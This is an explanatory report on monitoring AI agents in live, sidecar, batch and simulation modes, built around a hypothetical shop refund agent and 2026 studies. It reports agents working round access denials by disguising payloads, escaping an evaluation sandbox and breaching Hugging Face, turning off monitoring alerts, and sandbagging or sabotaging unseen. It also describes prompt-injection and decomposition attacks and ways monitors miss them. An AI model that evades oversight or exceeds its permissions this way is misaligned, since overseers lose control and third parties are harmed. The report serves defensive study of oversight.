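On an easier benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, LivePlan raised the success rate by 5 to 11 percentage points. Across both benchmarks, it added an average of $0.08 per task. The cost tripled for DeepSeek-V3 on SWE-bench Pro, partly because the agent stopped taking shortcuts and its runs grew from 16 steps to 30.

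Much of the improvement comes from having a stronger model to consult. LivePlan's rules added two to five points over an advisor on a fixed schedule, mostly because they did less harm. Across the three models, the scheduled advisor turned 99 failed runs into successes but made 44 runs fail that had succeeded without help, compared with 92 and 11 for LivePlan. In one run, the agent had just opened the faulty code when the scheduled advisor told it to keep searching. By the time the advisor suggested a patch, the agent had decided to finish.

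Some of these changes are due to chance, since an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on tasks where the unaided agent had got the same result twice. On those tasks, LivePlan's gains were 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4 points, more than a third smaller than before. These smaller figures may slightly understate the benefit, because the comparison left out borderline tasks, where help is most likely to make a difference.

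LivePlan called the advisor in 83 to 94% of runs, including many in which the agent would have succeeded anyway. That is acceptable when an alarm costs a few cents and leads to a suggestion, but the same rules would raise too many alarms to be useful if each one went to a person.

### When a rollback is safe

Advice leaves the agent's earlier mistakes in its conversation, where they can mislead it again. A rollback removes them by returning the agent to an earlier point. In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) decide whether to roll back based on what the agent did while it was off course.

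| What the agent did | Cause of the drift | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Only read data | A one-off mistake | Roll back and try again |
| Only read data | Something still there, such as an email with planted instructions | Roll back and warn the agent about it |
| Changed something | Any | Call a person |

An outside detector supplies the step where the drift may have begun. A small language model then works backwards from there, judging whether each step served the task. If a step didn't, the model lists any changes the agent made, looks up the applications' documentation and sorts the changes into reversible and irreversible ones. It stops once it has found several good steps in a row. If the agent only read data, the system rolls the conversation back to just before the earliest bad step. Otherwise, it sends a report to a person.

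Committed changes go to a person because erasing the conversation does not undo them. If the refund agent pays the wrong customer and the shop rolls back the conversation, the money is still gone, and the agent would continue with no record of the payment and wrong information about the account. But if the agent has only looked up the wrong order, a rollback restores everything that matters to the task.

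The paper counts a change as irreversible if the agent cannot restore the previous state with the information it has at that moment. For example, an agent that overwrites a delivery address can edit it again, but cannot restore the old one unless it kept a copy. Reversible changes also go to a person for now because the system does not yet reverse them itself, though the researchers plan to automate this.

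They tested the system on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday applications such as email and payments. A planted instruction reduced the agent's score to zero. After a one-off drift, the trained model brought a GPT-4o agent back to 27.5%, compared with 35.3% without drift. When the planted instruction remained after the rollback, the agent reached 35.0%, compared with its no-drift score of 42.5%. The weaker GPT-4o-mini reached 7.5%, compared with 20.0% without drift, because it often failed to use the warning.

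With only 40 tasks, these scores are imprecise. More importantly, the tests covered only drift while the agent was reading data, so they did not test the rule end to end on committed changes. They also relied on an outside detector to find the starting point, which is a hard part of the problem.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's project files along with its conversation at each decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point, and the software restores both and adds a summary of what went wrong. This improved success on long engineering tasks, but it cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. The agent's long-term memory also needs cleaning, because notes from abandoned turns can otherwise come back later (*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026).

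A rollback can cause new harm. *ACRFence* (2026) warns that an agent may repeat a payment after a rollback, and that the bank may accept it as a new one. The shop could prevent this by having its payment service refuse a second refund for the same item. Support for rollback is also rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

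Delaying risky actions can avoid the need for a rollback. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that holding outside actions in a buffer for validation reduced irreversible mistakes. The shop could hold each refund for 30 seconds before sending it to the payment service. A monitor that takes 8 seconds to reach a verdict would then have time to cancel the refund, and the customer would hardly notice the delay. The shop would in effect be using live mode for that one tool.

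### The cost of wrong interruptions

Interrupting an agent can turn a run that was going well into a failure. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to predict which runs would fail, and it scored 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When it predicted failure, it either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of research questions, this cut one model's success rate from 64% to 38% but hardly affected another's.

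Whether intervention helps depends on three rates. Let f be the share of runs that fail without the monitor, r the share of those that it rescues, and s the share of successful runs that it spoils. Then

change in success rate = f × r − (1 − f) × s

This is positive only when f is greater than s / (r + s). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, the monitor rescued 12% of failing runs and spoiled 56% of successful ones, so the agent would have to fail more than 82% of the time for the monitor to help. The agent failed 89% of the time, and in the full test the monitor raised its success rate by up to 2.8 points. On the two easier benchmarks, no form of intervention improved any model's results.

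The same formula explains LivePlan's advantage. In the paper's counts for MiniMax-M2.5, LivePlan rescued about 17% of failing runs and spoiled about 5% of successful ones, so it helps any agent that fails more than about 23% of the time. The scheduled advisor rescued slightly more but spoiled 12%, which raises the threshold to about 41%. The agent failed 47.5% of the time without help, so the scheduled advisor helped only slightly.

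The quality of the intervention seems to matter as much as the quality of the alarm. A warning that failure is likely gives the agent little to work with, while LivePlan's advisor suggests a specific next step. *RESCUE* (2026) found that monitors for robots passed 61 of 75 tests of detection and timing, but acting on their alarms did not prove better than never intervening in any of 15 comparisons. *Learn then Bet* limits how often a monitor intervenes wrongly, but its statistical guarantee does not cover the intervention's effect on the run.

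The refund agent rarely fails, so interruptions are harder to justify. Suppose a monitor prevents the harm in half of the 12 bad sessions each day and wrongly interrupts 1% of the others, or about 100 sessions. If more than six of those 100 customers give up or get the wrong result, the monitor spoils more sessions than it saves. If a harmful action costs the shop ten times as much as a spoiled session, the monitor could still be worth using with up to 60 spoiled sessions a day.

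Operators can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested one monitor at two thresholds on runs of a coding agent. The strict threshold caught only 11.3% of failures but gave no false alarms, so it suits an automatic reset. The looser one caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct, which the paper describes as good enough for alerting a person. Most of these runs probably failed, since the monitor's reported improvement over its baseline was only about 2%. An operator whose agent usually succeeds should expect a much larger share of false alarms.

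### What this mode misses

The clearest gap in sidecar monitoring is fast, irreversible actions. OpenAI's model released its method in a single public submission. Tools that can do this kind of damage in one call need a live check or a delay.

Faults present from the start are harder to find. If the refund agent has misread the returns policy since launch, its approved runs contain the same mistake, and a monitor that uses those runs as its reference will treat it as normal. A written list of faults can have the same weakness. Meta based Wink's categories on runs that users had marked with a "Dislike", so a fault that users never noticed was unlikely to be included.

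Some harm raises no drift signal. The refund agent might look up an order, read the policy and pay the correct amount to a fraudster who has taken over the customer's account, and every step would look ordinary. LivePlan can also miss harm, because its rules check how the agent works rather than what its code does. An agent could follow those rules by finding the fault, patching it and validating the patch, and still introduce a security hole.

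A monitor that reads the whole trajectory also reads any hostile text in it. Claude Code's auto mode removes tool results before passing the transcript to its classifier, but a monitor looking for drift often needs those results to judge whether a step made sense. El Hamraoui and colleagues require any recovery system to resist the content that misled the agent, since the same planted instruction could mislead both the agent and the recovery system, but they do not report testing this resistance.

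## Batch mode: reviewing recorded runs

Batch review comes too late to change a run, but it can find faults that live and sidecar monitors missed. The example below shows how this might work for the shop's refund agent.

1. The orchestration layer stores a trace of every session.
2. Software selects the sessions to review, either all 10,000 of the day's sessions or a sample.
3. A strong language model reads each selected session and gives it a category and a severity.
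4. Software groups similar cases, so that 30 copies of one mistake appear as a single fault.
5. The most serious cases go to a member of staff, who works out what happened.
6. The shop compensates customers and corrects the agent's instructions, its tools or the rules of its live monitor.

### What the extra time allows

The agent isn't waiting for a verdict, so the reviewer can be a larger model that reasons for several minutes. The reviewer also reads the 32 kilobytes of distinct text in a refund session only once, while a live monitor that reread the conversation before every tool call would process close to 260 kilobytes. For the same money, the shop could use a reviewer that costs about eight times as much per word, or somewhat less if the live monitor can reuse earlier processing.

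A finished run is also easier to judge than one in progress. A changed delivery address looks ordinary until the agent sends a replacement parcel there. Some evidence arrives only after the session, such as the payment provider's nightly list of refunds or a customer's complaint three days later. The shop could review each session within minutes and recheck the doubtful ones when this evidence arrives.

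Finally, a batch reviewer can compare sessions with each other. This can expose harm that no single session reveals.

### OpenAI's review of its internal coding agents

OpenAI uses batch review for the coding agents its staff use. These agents can access some of the company's systems and read the code behind its safeguards, and they have sometimes tried to change those safeguards. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the review system as of March 2026.

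GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, reads the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results, and looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or internal security rules. It assigns a category and a severity within 30 minutes of the end of an interaction, and suspicious cases go to human reviewers. People do not routinely read the rest, which OpenAI says protects staff privacy.

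Over five months, the system reviewed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations, or roughly seven a day, raised alerts of moderate severity, and many of those were tests by OpenAI staff. No real conversation reached the highest level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming.

In one flagged case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and built a payload in small steps, so that no single step looked obviously wrong. Eventually it switched to a method that respected the restriction. A reviewer who saw the whole sequence could recognise the attempt, but only after it had ended.

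The monitor covered more than 99.9% of standard internal coding traffic, and the traffic it missed came mainly from custom or local set-ups. Out of tens of millions of trajectories, that gap could amount to tens of thousands of runs, and unusual set-ups may well carry more risk than average. The figure also applied only to coding agents. It excluded OpenAI's research evaluations, which also give models tools and where the company's most serious incident of the year began.

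### Why agreement with employees proves little

OpenAI said the monitor flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, and others that might have gone unnoticed. This is weak evidence that the monitor catches most bad behaviour, because employees report what they notice, and conspicuous problems are also easier for a model to detect.

Suppose 100 sessions contain misbehaviour, 20 of it obvious and 80 of it subtle. Employees report 10 of the obvious cases. A monitor that catches all the obvious cases and none of the subtle ones would catch every case the employees reported and still miss 80% of the misbehaviour.

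The number of reports matters as well. Even if employees reported a random selection of the bad sessions, and there were five reports, a monitor that caught only 55% of bad sessions would catch all five reported sessions about one time in 20.

A better test is to plant known misbehaviour and count how much of it the monitor catches. OpenAI did this with an agent that tries to sabotage code changes, and its latest monitor caught every attempt. The company concedes that this test is easier than real deployment in several respects. Tarre also reports that OpenAI admits it cannot yet confidently measure the false negative rate on open-ended traffic. The absence of highest-level alerts is therefore reassuring about blatant scheming, but much less so about misbehaviour that is hard to detect.

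### Choosing which sessions to review

A shop that can't afford to review every session can take a random sample. If it reviews a share s of its sessions, and m of the day's sessions are harmful, then

probability of reviewing at least one harmful session ≈ 1 − (1 − s)^m

With twelve harmful sessions among 10,000, the chances are:

| Sessions reviewed a day | Share | Chance of including a harmful one |
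|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 11% |
| 500 | 5% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 72% |
| 2,200 | 22% | 95% |

These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every harmful session it reads. Even at 22%, the sample would contain fewer than three of the day's twelve harmful sessions on average, so the shop would not contact most of the affected customers.

Even if 100 randomly chosen sessions contain no harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, or 300 harmful sessions a day. Random sampling works much better for common faults. A fault that affects 5% of sessions would appear in a sample of 100 more than 99% of the time.

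To find rare faults, the shop has to choose sessions that are more likely to contain them. Suppose a check that takes little compute flags 1,000 sessions a day, including nine of the twelve harmful ones. If the reviewer then reads 100 of the flagged sessions, its chance of finding at least one harmful session rises from 11% to 61%, even though it reads no more sessions than before.

OpenAI's LASER, a sampling method for evaluating the safety of conversations, is also designed to find the most informative cases. It combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models. The shop could do something similar by having a strong model label a few hundred sessions and training a small classifier on those labels to pick the next batch.

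With targeted selection, the reviewer never reads the three harmful sessions that the initial check missed, and the shop doesn't know they exist. To estimate how many harmful sessions the check misses, the shop also has to review a modest random sample of the unflagged sessions.

### How far a fault spreads before the review

The refund agent pays 6,000 refunds a day, or 250 an hour if the traffic is even. If a software update corrupts every refund and the review comes 30 minutes after each session, the agent will have paid about 125 wrong refunds before the first verdict. If a person then takes another 30 minutes to confirm the problem and switch off the tool, the total reaches 250. If the review runs only once a night, the agent could pay 6,000 wrong refunds before the review detects the fault.

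For a fault this widespread, reviewing a small sample promptly is better than reviewing every run the next morning. A 1% sample would include its first corrupted refund after an average of about 100 refunds, or 24 minutes.

The twelve scattered harmful actions occur about two hours apart, so another one rarely happens during a 30-minute delay. For these actions, finding them matters more than finding them quickly. A team that has to choose between speed and coverage could therefore review a small sample quickly to catch sudden breakdowns and review all the runs more slowly to find rare mistakes.

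### Harm split across turns

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests monitors on decomposition and prompt injection attacks, using about 6,200 transcripts with matching harmless cases. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection attack, the harmful instruction reaches the agent through a tool result, such as an email.

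Each harmful transcript has a marked harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one example, an agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and emails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first alarm falls between those two messages. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and one at message 71 would come after it had sent the data.

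The benchmark includes 17 monitor set-ups. Given a random harmful transcript and a random harmless one, monitors that judged the agent's actions ranked the harmful one higher about 95% of the time for decomposition attacks and 99% for injections. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation did so only 52% of the time for injections, hardly better than chance. This is plausible because in an injection attack the user's own request is harmless, and the harm lies in what the agent does with the planted instruction.

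When Pramod and colleagues counted only alarms inside the harm window, every monitor did poorly on decomposition attacks. That is a serious weakness in a live or sidecar monitor. Timing matters much less for a batch monitor, which always reviews a run after it ends, so the ranking scores are more relevant there. A late alarm can still lead the operator to suspend an account or warn a victim.

The results may overstate how well monitors would work in deployment. A language model wrote the agent's side of the conversations and simulated the tools, and real attackers can invent methods that the benchmark lacks. The researchers also allow monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, which for the refund agent would mean up to about 1,000 false alarms a day.

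### Patterns across sessions and accounts

Each of the benchmark's transcripts follows one central agent in one conversation, but an attacker can spread the work over several sessions, accounts or agents. For example, six customer accounts might each ask the refund agent for money back on a broken kettle. Each session might look proper on its own, but if all six give the same delivery address, one fraudster is probably behind them.

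Giving a monitor more history does not always solve this. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Hills and colleagues (2026) on an agent that spread a hidden task over a series of code changes. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed it. The only one that caught it kept a running record of suspicious signs.

The shop could apply the same idea by keeping a record for each customer, address and payment card and updating it after every session. A new account that shares an address with a recent refund and a claim without a photograph might each add one point. No single point would justify an alert, but a person would review any address that collected eight in a week. The shop would have to keep these records after the sessions end, so it would also be storing suspicions about customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

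Grouping similar sessions can also reveal mistakes by the agent. Suppose the agent misreads one clause of the returns policy in 30 sessions a day and overpays by $3 each time. A reviewer that scores sessions separately would rate each one low severity, so none would reach a person. Software that groups the reviewer's short descriptions would produce one cluster of 30 nearly identical errors, and the cause would be fairly easy to find.

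Anthropic's Clio, described in December 2024, was an early system of this kind for ordinary chat. A model summarised each conversation, software grouped similar summaries, and another step produced a description of each group without personal details. Analysts worked with the groups instead of the conversations, and Clio dropped groups too small to hide an individual. In one case it revealed a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce search-engine spam, although the individual conversations looked harmless.

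The same privacy rule limits what such a system can find. If the shop hid every group with fewer than 50 sessions, it would never learn about the six kettles or the 30 overpayments. Aggregate analysis is good for discovering common behaviour that nobody thought to look for, but finding rare harm requires access to individual cases.

### When alerts do not lead to action

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes a chronology of what the company detected.

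| Date | What happened | Response at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the research network | Responders traced it to an evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the crash of a package server | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access; they rebuilt the server, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
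| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual account activity | Responders began to stop the evaluation about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI connected the two incidents and informed Hugging Face |

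Earlier, around 26 May, an internal team had noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the record as missed warnings and failures to act on them.

The first alert in the table came two weeks before the breach. Responders investigated it and correctly identified its source but did not recognise how serious it was. On 5 July, the people leading detection and response still did not know what the agents' messages to each other meant. A faster monitor would have helped little at that point, because the delay came from how people interpreted the alerts and who heard about them.

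The alerts came from tools that watch networks, accounts and servers. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running on the evaluations where the incident began. Responders therefore had evidence of strange network traffic but no automatic account of what the agents were trying to do.

### Wider and faster monitoring since August

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says that the company's earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and use of a model with tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the stronger Astra model, the requirement covers all use with tools.

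The new rules also require the system to page the safety, security and research teams after a serious alert. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the evaluation kept running because nobody had decided to stop it.

By late October, the system had four layers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* and Diario TI describe them as follows.

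1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms.
2. A model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context that the agent had.
3. An investigating agent reads the full history, checks the purpose of the task and can run code in an isolated environment to test the evidence.
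4. For sensitive work, another automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5% of the activity that the first layer doesn't flag. A targeted selection needs this check for missed cases, but the check finds them slowly when harm is rare. If the refund agent's first layer flagged 1,000 sessions a day and passed the other 9,000, two of which were harmful, a 5% sample of those 9,000 would contain 450 sessions. It would include a missed case about once every ten days.

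Internal coding traffic and the most advanced training runs skip the first layer and go straight to the model reviewer, which runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up context. OpenAI is moving towards a maximum of 30 minutes between checks. For a single turn this is still batch review, but in a session lasting days, a verdict after one turn can prevent later actions, as in sidecar mode.

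OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, though this varies widely by type of work. Anthropic's output classifiers add far less overhead, but they only screen text, while OpenAI's system investigates whole trajectories.

OpenAI has tested the new system on a recording of the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The alert would have helped only if people had acted on it. OpenAI also ran the test itself, on an incident it had already studied, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared.

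A real case in September is better evidence. During a training run, a model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, while the run was still under way. With the same delay, the shop would have paid about 75 faulty refunds before anyone started investigating. But one success isn't enough to estimate a catch rate, and OpenAI has not published one for the new system.

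### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

OpenAI's reviewers read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that this can be far more effective than reading actions and outputs alone. For example, an agent that edits a test file may be fixing the test or cheating on it. The edit can look the same either way, but the reasoning may show which it was. The same page warns that this advantage may be fragile, because changes in model training could make the reasoning less informative.

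According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning.

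Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show that it can, not that it tends to. The company's other evaluations found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security restrictions. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.

That last figure is hard to interpret by itself. A model may get fewer flags because it misbehaves less or because it writes less about its misbehaviour. To tell which, OpenAI would need measures that don't depend on the model's reasoning, such as checks on what the agent changed. The company concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond the chain of thought, and it has extended monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools.

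The agent also must not be able to change the records or alerts. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened or turned off alerts in a monitoring system (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). The refund agent should not have permission to edit its own traces or the settings of the software that reviews them. The shop's comparison of refunds with the payment provider's list would also help, because it relies on neither the agent's reasoning nor its records.

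### How far to trust a model as judge

Reviewing thousands of sessions by hand is rarely practical, so the quality of batch review depends largely on the model that scores them. When METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the July incident, it received about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) acknowledges that staff had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

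METR also used a classifier to sort the agents' messages by purpose. The classifier was especially poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the automated scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so the investigators merged the two categories. The three model judges in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* also disagreed about why agents had exceeded their permissions. Models may answer broad questions, such as whether a session deserves a closer look, more reliably than detailed questions about causes.

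Errors that seem small can ruin an estimate of how common harm is. If a judge flags a share q of all sessions, catches a share r of the harmful ones and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, then

estimated share of harmful sessions = (q − f) / (r − f)

Suppose the shop's judge catches 83% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 110 sessions a day, or 1.1%, and the formula would correctly give about 12 harmful sessions. But if the shop believed the false positive rate was 0.9%, the formula would give 24. To measure that rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, staff would have to check the verdicts on almost 40,000 harmless sessions. They could far more easily read the 110 flagged sessions, count the real cases, and estimate the missed ones from a random sample.

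A judge built on the same model as the agent may misread the returns policy in the same way and approve the mistake. A sufficiently uncooperative model might even protect a copy of itself. Adding a second judge from another developer reduces both risks, although models trained on similar data can still share errors. The shop should use fixed rules for questions they can settle, such as whether the refund exceeded the price, and keep the judge for cases that need interpretation.

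### How much people can review

At ten minutes each, reviewing the shop's 110 flagged sessions would take more than 18 hours of staff time a day, and 100 of the sessions would be harmless. An investigating model with access to the order records could clear many of the harmless ones before staff review them. If it removed 90% of the false alarms and kept all ten real cases, staff would have about 20 sessions to read, half of them harmful, which would take under three and a half hours.

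Part of the gain is that reviewers stay more attentive. A person who has just dismissed 40 false alarms is likely to read the next one less carefully, just as testers in Anthropic's study of approval prompts missed dangerous commands more often later in a session. The shop can measure its reviewers' attention by adding a few staged harmful sessions to the queue each week and counting how many they recognise.

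The alert count can be low even when a lot is going wrong, because the operator chooses how severe a case must be to reach a person, and a higher threshold means fewer alerts. OpenAI's safety and security teams could handle their seven moderate alerts a day, but that count excludes any milder problems below the threshold. The shop could have a person read a few low-severity cases each day to check whether the judge rates their severity too low.

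Staff also need the authority to act and a rule for uncertain cases. If the shop adopted OpenAI's rule from August, it would suspend refunds whenever reviewers could not clear a serious alert within 30 minutes. Each half hour of suspension would delay about 125 refunds, nearly all of them legitimate. The rule is reasonable if such alerts are rare and usually correct, but with several false alerts a day, managers would soon be under pressure to relax it.

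### Turning findings into fixes

Once a reviewer confirms a fault, the shop has to fix the cause, which may lie in the agent's instructions, a tool that returns misleading results or a missing limit. It also has to deal with past cases, and can search its stored traces for the same pattern and contact every affected customer, not only the one whose session raised the alert. A fault that can cause serious harm in a single call also needs a live rule.

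The fix can be simple. In the "Access is denied" case, OpenAI found that its standing instructions to the agent had encouraged the behaviour, and it rewrote them. Through continued monitoring, the company found that similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. A confirmed failure can also become a test for later versions, as happened with OpenAI's long-running model.

Confirming that a fix has worked takes more data when the fault is rare. Suppose new instructions halve the refund agent's harmful actions from twelve a day to six. Daily counts vary by chance, so a single day with six cases would prove little. A full review that caught every case would find about 84 in the week before the change and about 42 in the week after, which is a clear difference. A shop that reviewed a random 1% of its sessions would need almost two years on each side of the change to collect as many cases.

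## Simulation mode: testing the agent before real users meet it

Live, sidecar and batch monitors all work on sessions with real customers, so the shop may discover a new fault only after it has hurt someone. In simulation mode, the shop can run thousands of invented or replayed sessions overnight, give two versions of the agent the same requests, and fix the faults it finds before release. How well the results predict the agent's behavior with real customers depends on how closely the simulation resembles the shop's actual work.

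### The parts of a simulation

A simulation consists of a set of tasks, a simulated customer, simulated tools, the agent under test and a judge. One simulated session of the refund agent could run as follows.

1. The software picks a task. For example, a customer's kettle arrived broken, and they want the refund on a different card from the one they paid with, which the policy forbids.
2. A language model plays the customer. Its private instructions describe what the customer wants, what they know and how they write.
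3. The agent replies, using the same instructions and orchestration layer that it would use with real customers.
4. When the agent calls a tool, the software intercepts the call and returns an invented result in the real tool's format.
5. The conversation continues until the customer gets what they want, gives up or reaches a limit on messages.
6. The judge scores the session. A fixed check can compare the simulated database with the state it should be in. A model can judge the rest, such as whether the agent explained the refusal.

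A fault in any of these parts can look like a fault in the agent. For example, if the stand-in order service gives the kettle's price as $40 on the first call and $45 on the second, the agent may refund the wrong amount.

The choice of tasks limits what the test can find. Tasks written from the refund policy will cover its rules but not the odd requests that customers make. Some of these requests will appear in tasks drawn from past conversations, but only those that customers have already made.

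### Synthetic customers or recorded conversations

The customer's messages can come from a fixed script, a model or a recording.

| Method | Source of the customer's messages | How much of a session it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Lines written in advance | All of it | The next line may not fit the agent's reply |
| Synthetic customer | A model, during the session | All of it | Models don't behave like people |
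| Replay | Real customers | Usually one reply | The recording fits only the old agent |

Suppose the shop replays a conversation in which the old agent asked for a photograph of the kettle and the customer sent one. If the new agent offers a refund straight away, the customer's next recorded message no longer makes sense. The shop can stop the replay after the new agent's first reply, or let a synthetic customer take over.

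Replay preserves the real mix of requests, including misspellings and half-explained problems. But it also puts customers' messages to a new use, so the shop needs permission and should remove personal details first. Synthetic customers are more useful when no recording exists, for instance before the shop gives its agent a new tool for exchanging goods.

### How simulated customers differ from real ones

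*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares human and simulated customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. In the study, 451 people played the customer, and then 31 language models played the same role with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time.

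The models simulating users made the agent's job easier. They gave full details early, stayed polite and went along with the agent's mistakes. Short messages made up 1% of GPT-4o's messages and 29% of people's. Polite phrases appeared in 49% of GPT-4o's messages and 15% of people's. A real customer might write only "kettle broken", and the agent would have to work out which of two orders they meant.

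The participants were also acting, with none of their own money at stake, so real customers may differ from the models even more. Zhou and colleagues tried rewriting one model's instructions to reflect what they had learned about people. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The model that plays the customer can change the test result. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and changed only the customer model. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across seven customer models. A team that switched customer models between two tests could easily mistake the difference for a change in its agent.

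An agent can also score well on a flawed test. In 24.4% of the successful sessions, the simulated customer had broken its own instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. One opened the conversation with a name and phone number. Early disclosure hardly changed the success rate, but the agent made about one fewer tool call in these sessions. The refund agent could pass such a test without showing that it asks customers who they are. The 24.4% is approximate because Jain and Sandhu used one model both to write the criteria and to grade the customers, and one person checked a sample.

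Simulated customers can make an agent look worse as well as better. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks, chosen to range from never solved to always solved in five simulated runs. The agent's average success rate on them was 50% in simulation and 45.2% with participants in the United States. These averages are close because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved in simulation, and 39% of the time on tasks it had solved in three of the five runs. Some of the difference between simulated and real results is chance, since a task can fail five times in a row through bad luck and look harder than it is.

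The simulation also represented some customers better than others. The gap between simulated and real success rates, measured at each level of difficulty and then averaged, was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often for the second group, which a shop that tested only with simulated customers would probably not notice.

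The causes of failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed simulated sessions and 45 failed human ones, and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the human ones. In most of the failed human sessions, the customer had misunderstood the task or followed only part of it. A team that relied on simulation might therefore work on the agent's execution when the agent's main problem is handling confused customers.

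Even an exact check of the database can give a different result from the customer's own judgment. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people considered the task a success in 70.6% of the sessions that the benchmark had marked as failures. They also considered 33% of the benchmark's successes to be failures or only partly successful. Some participants may have missed a wrong entry, but other researchers have found errors in this benchmark's tasks and scoring. The shop should have someone read a sample of both passes and failures before it trusts the totals.

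Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people. If version B of the refund agent beats version A with simulated customers but not with staff playing customers, the shop should not rely on the simulated result.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, avoids most of these problems by starting from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

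1. The software picks random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes the reply and everything after it.
2. The candidate model writes a new reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Model graders with fixed instructions count each known kind. The share of replies that contain it is the forecast for the new model.
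5. After release, the same graders count the same behaviours in real traffic, which shows how good the forecast was.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. The conversations took place from August 2025 to March 2026 and covered four models in the GPT-5 series. The study left out business customers, conversations with attached files and the Codex coding agent, so the main results describe ordinary chat more than agents.

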